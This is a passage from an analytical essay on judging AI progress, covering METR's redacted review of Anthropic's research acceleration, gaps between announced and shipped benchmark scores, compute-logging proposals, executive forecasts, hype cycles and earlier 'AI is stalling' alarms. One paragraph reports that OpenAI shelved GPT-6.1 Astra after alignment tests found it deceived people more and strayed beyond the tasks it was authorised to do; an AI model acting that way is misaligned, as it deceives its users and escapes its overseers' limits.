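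They mainly used AECI because Anthropic had AECI scores for models it hadn't released. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A year at the new rate adds more points than the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Drawing also on the other evidence, METR concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was probably improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean that progress had barely sped up, but not that it had slowed.

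AP (2026) simplified the result when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and its comparison period ended in October 2025, so by this account the faster growth had already begun a year before the report.

Outsiders can't check most of the work. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models.

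Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. Trusting METR is still better than relying on a company's description of itself, because METR chose what to conclude. The redactions are not evidence that the true figure is higher or lower.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence against an imminent stall at Anthropic, but it is less informative about companies with fewer chips or weaker models. A bottleneck might also become obvious only once a company reaches it. Much of METR's data came from tasks with clear answers, where a shortage of checkable rewards would be hardest to see.

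### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4-fold. METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and suggest that the true figure is near 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparisons with their scores would understate its progress. Testing Anthropic's old and new models independently under identical conditions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

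A single large advance could also look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's index rises at a steady 15 points a year, but halfway through one year a new, larger class of model adds a one-time jump of 8 points. A straight line fitted to scores spread evenly over that year would rise by 27 points, 1.8 times the underlying rate. Growth would return to 15 points the following year.

Anthropic's new class was Mythos. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart using only the largest type of Claude model at each date. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well. METR argued against a jump alone, and dprkay agrees that the pace has probably increased too. This fit still needs testing on new data, and the first such evidence is Anthropic's internal model from November, which came after METR's visit. Its large lead over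 Fable 5.2 makes a return to the old pace less likely, unless that lead comes from another increase in size.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, and Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 operations is consistent with that. More chips for experiments could still be a cause, as Tadepalli argued. Another possible cause, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic got its one-time gain from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

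### How much AI speeds up the research

METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share is below half, which would put that figure below 1.45.

Other records from Anthropic give very different numbers:

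| What Anthropic measured | Gain | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8-fold | Counts quantity, not value |
| Staff members' view of their own productivity | 4-fold | People judge this badly |
| Speed of research, in the private August risk report | Just under 2-fold | Outsiders can't see the evidence |
| Growth of AECI | 1.9-fold | Has causes other than AI |

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that it would still imply that each researcher's output had more than doubled, if new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. With the square-root formula used earlier for code and revenue, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research, but discounting for longer and less useful code lowered the result to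 1.5 times.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research describes one possible meaning of the fourfold figure. Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to lose all of it and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

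These figures also measure different things, so they need not agree. Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling research labour while computation grows as before makes software progress 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast, and quadrupling it makes progress 2.1 times as fast. AI labour alone would have to multiply research labour by about 2.7 to account for a speed-up of 1.7. That multiple is higher than Greenblatt's estimate and lower than the staff's, and nobody has measured the actual multiple directly.

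A company's public summary can also omit information from its private record. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could easily have taken to mean something like 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

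METR's separate review of Anthropic's risk report agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating, a problem that internal access doesn't solve.

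### Records of real work

Developers also record how often their AI agents succeed at tasks that employees need done. Naam uses these data to criticize benchmark trends. At an 80% success rate, Naam calculates, time horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. By that calculation, a model with a time horizon of 40 hours on the benchmarks would have a horizon of only about an hour on real work.

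This is strong evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what a model can do in an office. OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly between June and October, which would be more worrying for anyone expecting continued fast progress, but employees can choose different tasks as the model changes.

Suppose that in June, 80% of the two-hour tasks that staff give an agent are tidy and the rest are messy. The agent completes 90% of the tidy tasks and 40% of the messy ones, or 80% overall. By October, a better agent completes 95% of the tidy tasks and 55% of the messy ones, so staff now give it mostly messy tasks, which make up 60% of the total. The overall success rate falls to 71%, although the new agent is better at both kinds of task.

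A developer could avoid this by keeping a fixed sample of real tasks from one month and giving each new model those tasks with the same tools and time limits. If the success rate on that sample stopped rising while AECI continued to rise, this would suggest that gains on well-specified tests were no longer improving performance on ordinary work.

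## Comparing announcements with what is shipped

Most outsiders never see a developer's internal records, so they judge progress from announcements and from the products they can use. These can give opposite impressions. A developer may announce scores that no customer can reproduce, or sell a model that is months behind its best one.

Recording three dates for each claimed advance helps separate announcements from releases: when the developer announced it, when selected outsiders could first use it, and when anyone could. A useful record also includes the developer's score and an independent score, each with the model tested, the test version, the amount of computation used and its cost. If the scores differ, these details narrow down the reasons.

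Comparing the best new model with the best old one, released or not, can show whether the frontier has moved, while comparing released models with each other can show what customers have gained. People often compare an announced model with a released one, which answers neither question.

### OpenAI's o3 before and after its release

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and at first gave access only to people helping to test its safety, according to live notes by the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI released a model called o3 to the general public on April 16, 2025.

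The announcement featured o3's results on two hard tests. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, scored o3 on it. OpenAI did its own scoring on FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems.

| | Preview, December 2024 | Released model, 2025 |
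|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, scored by ARC Prize | 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle, 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at the low setting, 53% at medium, 60.8% at high |
| Cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle | $26 and $4,560 | $0.50 at high |
| FrontierMath | Over 25%, scored by OpenAI | About 10%, scored by Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath problems | Probably 180 | 290 |

On ARC-AGI-1 the type of test and the tester stayed the same, so the difference in scores must come from the computation or the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) shows what the extra computation did. The o3 preview wrote about 335,000 tokens per puzzle with six attempts and 57 million with 1,024, or about 56,000 per attempt in both cases. The higher score therefore came from more attempts, not longer ones. Using 172 times the computation cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. ARC Prize could pay a person about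 $5 to solve a puzzle.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the model had changed too, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The released o3 could read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles but said it had not directly trained the released model on any of them.

A later result suggests that computation does not fully explain the gap. In ARC Prize's listing, o3-pro, a released version that uses more computation, scored 59.3% at $4.16 a puzzle, while the ordinary o3 scored 60.8% at $0.50. Because o3-pro cost about eight times as much and scored no higher, the preview's 15-point lead probably came partly from the model itself or its training on similar puzzles. But o3-pro may use its computation differently from a system that makes six attempts, and it still cost much less than the preview.

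The preview's cost is an estimate because OpenAI never sold it. ARC Prize listed the six-attempt run at $200 a puzzle, using an older model's prices, and later lowered the estimate to $26, using o3-pro's prices. Depending on the estimate, the preview cost 400 times or about 50 times as much per puzzle as the released model.

Independent scores can also mislead. When ARC Prize first ran the released o3 at its high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. A careless reader could have reported that it matched the preview. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the model tended to return answers to easier puzzles first. The eventual score was about midway between 30% and 82%.

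### Why the FrontierMath scores differed

Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI research executive, said at the December launch that o3 could score over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". No other model on offer reached 2%. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI measured about 10% after the release. The higher score made the headlines, but an article carried by BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower one that matched Epoch AI's.

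Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used better software around the model, allowed it more computation or tested it on different problems. The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The released o3 solved about 29 of the 290 problems in the newer set. Even if that set included all 180 older problems and all 29 solved problems were among them, o3 would have scored only 16% on the older set.

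Differences in testing software and computation could explain a gap of this size without any change in the model. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model that customers could already use, solved 32% of FrontierMath at its high setting with a Python tool. The model scored only 11% with Epoch AI's own software, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. This nearly threefold difference is slightly larger than the one for o3. The FrontierMath scores are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI released a worse model than it had announced, while the ARC-AGI scores are fairly good evidence of it.

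OpenAI also had a closer connection to FrontierMath than most people knew in December. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see all but a holdout set. Access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. Comparing a model's scores on the holdout set with its scores on the problems OpenAI could see would help check whether it did, as long as the two sets are equally hard.

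The test kept changing after April 2025. In November, Epoch AI let models use ten times as many tokens because the models kept running out. In June 2026, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. o3's original 10% and a score from late 2026 therefore come from different problems and different token limits. Technical faults also add some noise. Epoch AI once had to mark 21 of 290 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing.

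Customers waited about a year for a model that did as well on ARC-AGI-1 as the preview had. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% in December 2025. OpenAI put its cost at about 1/390 of the preview's, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. That is about $12 a puzzle if the comparison is with the 1,024-attempt run. Another version of GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor on which the released o3 had scored below 3%.

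Shipped capability rose in April 2025, though by less than the December 2024 announcement had led people to expect. ARC Prize called the released o3, at its medium setting, the strongest public model it had tested. Its score was 53%, compared with 75.7% for the preview in December, so plotting the two scores on one line would make it look as if AI had got worse.

### The Llama 4 that topped up its rating

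When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement cited a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The rating was for an "experimental chat version". The site's operator, LMArena, soon said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The customised version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena said it would add the standard version to the site.

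The standard version did not stand out on tests that don't depend on votes. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* puts the standard version at 132 on the ECI, 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release and only two points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was ten months older.

Yann LeCun, then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. LeCun was unhappy with Meta's AI management and was starting his own company, but his remark about different models fits what LMArena had already disclosed.

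Even without a special chat version, a developer can raise its rating by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. Chatbot Arena let some companies do this. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before Llama 4's launch. If all 27 were equally good and their measured ratings varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. Its rating would then imply a 53% win rate against an equally good model, and the extra points could be enough to move it up a crowded ranking.

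Companies that test more variants also collect more of the site's questions. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, adding such data to a model's training raised its win rate on a test of similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller competitor whose models the site had shown to users less often, so they had an interest in the outcome. They disclosed this, and LMArena's own statement supports their point that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one on sale.

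Maverick's disappointing launch was evidence about Meta's progress rather than progress at the frontier. By Epoch AI's dates, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a new record on the ECI three days later.

Even a good independent benchmark score may not match what a customer gets from the product. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard the company sets for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index.

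### An edited video and an experimental mathematician

Demonstrations, like scores, need notes about settings, including what input the model received and how long it took to reply. In December 2023, Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat with a person about drawings and objects as they appeared on camera. Google had given the model still images and written prompts, and had shortened its answers for the video. The model could interpret the images, but the video did not show that it could hold a live conversation about them.

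On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best secondary school students. The model earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the company did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability "for several months", as Willison recorded. GPT-5, which came out in August, was unrelated to the Olympiad model.

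In July, the entry for this result would have had only an announcement date and a developer's score. The Decoder noted that nobody had independently confirmed the result. The same article reported that public models had done poorly when MathArena, an outside group, tested them on the same problems.

Comparable ability probably reached the public about four months later. In late November 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, which anyone could download. DeepSeek reported that it reached gold level on the same Olympiad. The solutions had been public since July, so the model could have learned from them, which makes this a weaker test than the one OpenAI's model took. Still, the delay was short enough that the poor public scores in July were a bad guide to how far AI was from Olympiad mathematics.

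### When products understate the frontier

Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer example of public releases lagging behind what a company has built. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, but restricted access because of its cybersecurity abilities. Nine days later, the company made Claude Opus 4.7 generally available. On Anthropic's own index, Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the trend line through the company's earlier models, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The trend line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was about one month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about five months ahead.

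Anthropic's general releases alone showed no change in its pace, but METR's independent test of the restricted model gave some evidence of one. Anthropic cited the result, a time horizon of 16 hours or more, which is close to the limit of METR's tasks. For withheld models, a test like this is much stronger evidence than an announcement, even when it gives only a lower bound.

The same problem affects estimates of the trend. Mowshowitz writes that a reader could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress in a chart of public models alone. The faster trend that METR found at Anthropic is clear only when the chart includes internal models. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies give their own models something like 10,000 times more computation than the public does. That figure is rough, but it means even a released model may do more inside the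 company than outside.

A company may also hold back a model because it fails a safety test. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

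In October, customers could not tell whether OpenAI had failed to build a better model, and outsiders had to consider that a company with a weak model might prefer to blame safety. An independent capability score for GPT-6.1 Astra would have settled the question immediately. Outsiders instead had to wait until November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and it went to the top of Epoch AI's index alongside Fable 5.2.

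### Telling a deliberate slowdown from a plateau

A delay could last much longer if companies agreed to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate the pace of frontier development. Under the common limits that Pachocki proposed and Kaplan discussed, public scores could stay flat for a year or more even if researchers knew how to raise them.

The outside signs of a technical plateau, a finished model that a company is holding back and an agreed cut in research would look similar at first. They should differ in other ways:

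| Evidence | Technical plateau | Finished model held back | Agreed cut in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unreleased model | No better than the released one | Clearly better | Slightly better, if at all |
| Computation spent on raising capability | Steady or rising | Steady or rising | Falls sharply |
| Companies outside the agreement | Catch up, then stall too | Keep improving | Keep improving and may take the lead |
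| After the restriction ends | No restriction to end | Public scores jump at once | Growth picks up some months later |

The third row takes time to apply. Companies that are behind can improve for some time by copying known methods, whether or not the leaders have hit a limit. Their progress is evidence about a limit only once they reach the level where the leaders stopped.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check the second row. Each company would log every computing job, with its chip-hours, purpose, model and user, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, a company without an agreement spends 66% of its computation on research to raise capability. Under an agreement, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

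Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the research staff stayed the same and research computation fell from 66 units to 20, software progress would slow to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58%, of its earlier rate. This leaves out the effect of smaller training runs. An index that had risen by 15.5 points a year would then rise by about 9. With the scatter assumed earlier, the expected shortfall would take about seven months to reach the alarm line, and an analyst who saw only the scores might then report diminishing returns. But the published totals would show the cut as soon as the company made it.

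Without audits, a company could easily falsify such totals by labeling capability research as safety work. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size wouldn't hide a fall from 66% to 20%, but it might hide a small breach of the agreement.

Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it divides its computation, and expects these figures to change if companies coordinate. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. These evaluators could compare unreleased models with released ones, which would help to show whether progress has slowed or the company is holding back its newer models. How much the public learned would depend on what the evaluators were free to publish.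 METR had broad access in 2026 but had to leave out most of its best evidence.

### How well executives have forecast progress

Executives see unreleased models, so their forecasts could in principle make up for what the public can't see. Their record is mixed.

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September, that was clearly false across the software industry. Whether it was true at Anthropic depended on which code was counted, and readers of Redwood Research argued about whether to count only code committed to the company's main repositories. The Redwood author who assessed the claim also guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even at 90%, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. Even if the forecast had come true on time, it would have implied less about productivity than many people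 assumed.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in late January 2025 that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead", as quoted by Willison. Ten weeks later, the standard version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked 15th on Epoch AI's index. Like many such statements, Zuckerberg's was a goal rather than a prediction, which makes it hard to score for accuracy, but an investor who treated it as a forecast would have been badly misled.

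LeCun made the opposite mistake in January 2022, while still Meta's chief AI scientist. He said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering that question correctly within about a year. Wei, who later worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model, also guessed too low. As a doctoral student in 2021, Wei predicted that the best AI would score 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by July 2025, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI’s Experimental AI Matches Gold Medal Math Olympiad Performance, GPT-5 Launch Soon*. Llama 4 Maverick, which was far from the best model of its time, scored 73% on the hardest level of that test, according to Epoch AI.

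Executives have reasons to overstate progress, because they need investors to pay for chips, researchers to join them and customers to sign long contracts. They also have reasons to understate it. An honest account may help competitors, and a modest forecast before a launch makes disappointment less likely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the Olympiad model that the company wanted "to set accurate expectations" for GPT-5, in a post quoted by Redwood Research.

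Safety rules can create another incentive to report low estimates. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a "dramatic acceleration", so an estimate just below twofold is more convenient for the company than one just above it. That is a reason to want an outside check of its estimate of just under twofold, though it doesn't show that the estimate was dishonest.

Incentives don't explain every error. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, and that Greenblatt had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Neither was selling a model, and both expected a much smaller speed-up than the roughly twofold one METR eventually estimated.

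These examples are too few to establish an accuracy rate, and they are a skewed sample because people remember bold forecasts that failed and forget dull ones that came true. But executives seem more dependable about models they have already tested than about the future. OpenAI's high score for o3 was probably real under the settings it used, and its July 2025 warning that the Olympiad model would stay private was right about GPT-5. Neither statement required predicting future research.

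Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. To make this prediction testable, OpenAI would have to say in advance which research the system must do without human help, at what cost, and who outside the company will check.

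## Trying the checks on past alarms

Sceptics have made at least three waves of claims that AI was stalling since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and enough time has passed to see what happened after each. All three began with disappointment, so it helps to know first how much we can usually learn about a technology from disappointment with it.

### How often technologies follow the hype cycle

Jackie Fenn of Gartner devised the hype cycle, which plots expectations against time, in 1995. She later called it "really an observation", as quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022). According to KDnuggets' *More than the Hype* (2017), the curve combines two others, an early burst of social excitement and a later rise in what engineers can deliver. The trough is the period after the excitement has gone and before a good product arrives, so there is no trough if engineers deliver early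 and no recovery if they never do.

Most technologies don't follow the whole hype cycle of peak, disappointment and recovery. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found results that didn't fit the model. They suggest keeping the three stages but adding them to existing models of how technologies mature.

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of Gartner's hype cycle charts, and his firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well". Of the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, object-oriented programming became commonplace, "emergent computing" disappeared, and speech recognition took decades longer than Gartner expected, according to Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts, and TechRecipe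 names cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink among the few that developed roughly as predicted. Many of the others died and some advanced with little notice, according to a summary of the review in *Worth Reading* (2020).

The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went through the full sequence, and that about six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out.

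Gartner's charts make recovery look more common than it is. The critic Gerard points out that some technologies vanish from later editions, while smartphones first appeared in 2006 on the slope of enlightenment, without an earlier peak. If, for example, 100 technologies fall into the trough and Gartner stops listing the 60 that die, the latest chart shows only the 40 that recovered.

Gartner put generative AI in the trough of disillusionment in its 2025 hype cycle for AI. In January 2026, it predicted that AI would stay there throughout the year but that spending on AI would rise steeply. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier rose from 150.0 to 162.5 between August 2025 and June 2026. So Gartner may have been right about the mood of corporate buyers, but the frontier still rose at a rate of about 15 points a year during the trough.

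### Failed capability and withdrawn funding in the AI winters

Historians call two long slumps in AI research "AI winters". Both included technical failures and funding cuts, which are easy to mistake for each other.

In a 1973 review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill argued that programs that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities grows too fast to search. A program that chooses among ten moves at each step has 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and a million billion after fifteen. This did limit the search methods of the time. But the council then cut support for AI at most British universities, which left few people there to look for better methods. Large-scale public funding did not return until 1983.

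Funding can end even after a technical success. The US defence research agency DARPA funded a five-year speech recognition programme. In 1976, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the programme's target of understanding sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words with few errors. DARPA still chose not to fund the planned follow-up.

The second winter began in the late 1980s with the fall of expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Some were useful. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON checked and completed orders for computers, and the company credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. But people had to update thousands of rules by hand, and the systems often failed on cases their rules didn't cover. In 1987, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed because ordinary workstations had become fast enough and cost less. DARPA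 also cut its AI spending. Research on neural networks continued, and by 1989 a team at Bell Labs had built one that could read handwritten postcodes.

The order of events helps show whether progress stopped because a method reached its limit or because people stopped spending on it. If results on a fixed problem stop improving while spending continues, the method has probably reached a limit. If the spending stops first, it is unclear whether the method could have improved further. Expert systems in the late 1980s were closer to the first pattern, and speech recognition in the 1970s was closer to the second.

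Spending on AI kept rising between 2023 and 2026, so none of the recent alarms coincided with a financial AI winter, though some people predicted one. In The Stack's *Is an AI winter coming?*, Marcus said in late 2024 that for AI companies "the economics are likely to be grim". His forecast was about money, so higher test scores alone can't refute it.

### The year after GPT-4

The first alarm was a general mood more than a single claim. GPT-4 was about ten times as large as the model behind the original ChatGPT, and many people expected an even larger GPT-5 soon. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* reported that a year and a half later, OpenAI had not released one, and Altman had said none would come in 2024. In June 2024, one technology journalist wrote that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4. He withdrew that judgement after reasoning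 models appeared.

The public frontier did stay flat for a year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI, and the next model to beat it, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost twelve months later. Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months.

Other developers improved quickly during that year, but only up to GPT-4's level, so their gains didn't show that anyone could pass it. Anthropic's best model, for example, rose by 7 points between July 2023 and February 2024.

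Checking computing power would have made the wait look less alarming. In *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024), Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, pointed out that GPT-4 arrived 33 months after GPT-3 and used roughly 100 times the computation. Another hundredfold step would need up to a million chips, more than any known cluster had. If training computation grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 34 months, which would have put the next comparable step around January 2026. A model that big could not have appeared in 2024, even if bigger models still brought gains.

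Developers also had a commercial reason to build smaller models. Epoch AI says demand after GPT-4's release probably far exceeded companies' expectations. When a company spends much of its money on answering customers, it can save money by training a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less. Companies could therefore make technical progress that gave customers lower prices and faster replies without setting a new record.

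Outsiders couldn't know how well OpenAI's work on reasoning was going. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote in March 2024 that the previous year would prove "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time", in a post that Willison (2024) quoted. He was right on this measure:

| Year starting in mid-March | Rise in the best ECI score |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.3 points |
| 2024 | 16.2 points |
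| 2025 | 15.9 points |

Aschenbrenner's employer stood to gain if people believed him, and outsiders at the time had no good way to tell his forecast from a sales pitch. GPT-4's score was also uncertain enough that performance could have risen or fallen by several points during the year that looked flat.

Time horizons had also returned to trend by the end of 2024. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a person four minutes, and o1 could complete 40-minute tasks. A tenfold increase over 21 months is a doubling every 6.3 months, slightly faster than METR's original seven-month trend. Someone who compared only those two models would not have noticed a pause.

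### The scaling wall of late 2024

The second alarm had much better evidence, including testimony from inside the companies. In November 2024, The Information reported that improvement in the models underlying ChatGPT appeared to be slowing, with OpenAI's next large model, Orion, as its main example. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, anonymous staff said that Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but that the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that Orion was not consistently better at programming.

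The staff's disappointment may have come partly from extrapolating a strong start. With the scaling-law exponent of 0.05 used earlier, the last three-quarters of the computation cuts the reducible loss by only about 7%. Sevilla, who had spoken to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought their expectations had been extremely high. Some had expected a model that could write a doctoral thesis.

Google's next Gemini had also reportedly improved more slowly than its developers hoped, and Anthropic had reportedly delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). Marcus went further, telling Booth, "Now it seems like we are stuck."

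Altman wrote that "there is no wall", and Anthropic said it had seen no deviation from scaling laws. Nearly everyone in the debate stood to gain if their own view prevailed. Altman and Amodei needed investors to keep funding bigger models. Sutskever's new company had less money and fewer chips than its rivals, so it would benefit if model size stopped mattering.

The frontier was rising fast on the ECI when the alarm began. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in September, scored 136.6, about 10 points above Claude 3 Opus from February. But neither the ECI nor METR's chart existed in November 2024. People had to rely on separate benchmarks, and Booth noted that o1-preview scored higher than GPT-4o on several and lower on others.

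However, there was public evidence of another way to improve models. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This showed only that the method could work in a narrow game, and nobody outside the companies knew how much it would improve a language model.

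Within weeks, on December 17, OpenAI released the full version of o1, which had an ECI score of 142.7. It announced o3 three days later. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that allowed a nearly controlled comparison because it used the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, which the company had released less than four weeks before. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, so reasoning training had added 6.6 points without a larger base model, about as much as non-reasoning models were gaining in a year.

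Archivo IA's *The Wall* identifies Orion as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on February 27, 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its results confirmed much of The Information's story. An older version of Epoch AI's index gives InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, a score of 104.6, though with a very wide margin of error. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.2. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was 11 points, about half the gain from InstructGPT to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 set a record for models without reasoning, but it scored 5 points below o1, which was released ten weeks earlier.

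The alarm was therefore largely right that pretraining gains were slow at OpenAI, where the main models' loss hardly fell until 2026. It was wrong as a forecast of capability, because the next advance came from reasoning models. Some sceptics drew a more careful conclusion from GPT-4.5. *A Bear Case*, a forecast from early 2025, predicted that pretraining would keep progressing but with steeply diminishing returns in how generally intelligent models seemed. Later index scores don't refute that view, because the index leans towards mathematics and code.

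It is still unclear why pretraining gains were slow. Companies may have got less from each increase in computation, or they may have invested less in larger base models. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The part of the alarm that was right mattered for policy. Booth pointed out that American reporting rules and export controls were based on the expectation that progress would come from ever larger training runs. If progress came from better methods instead, these policies would apply to less of it.

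### How Narayanan and Kapoor's essay held up

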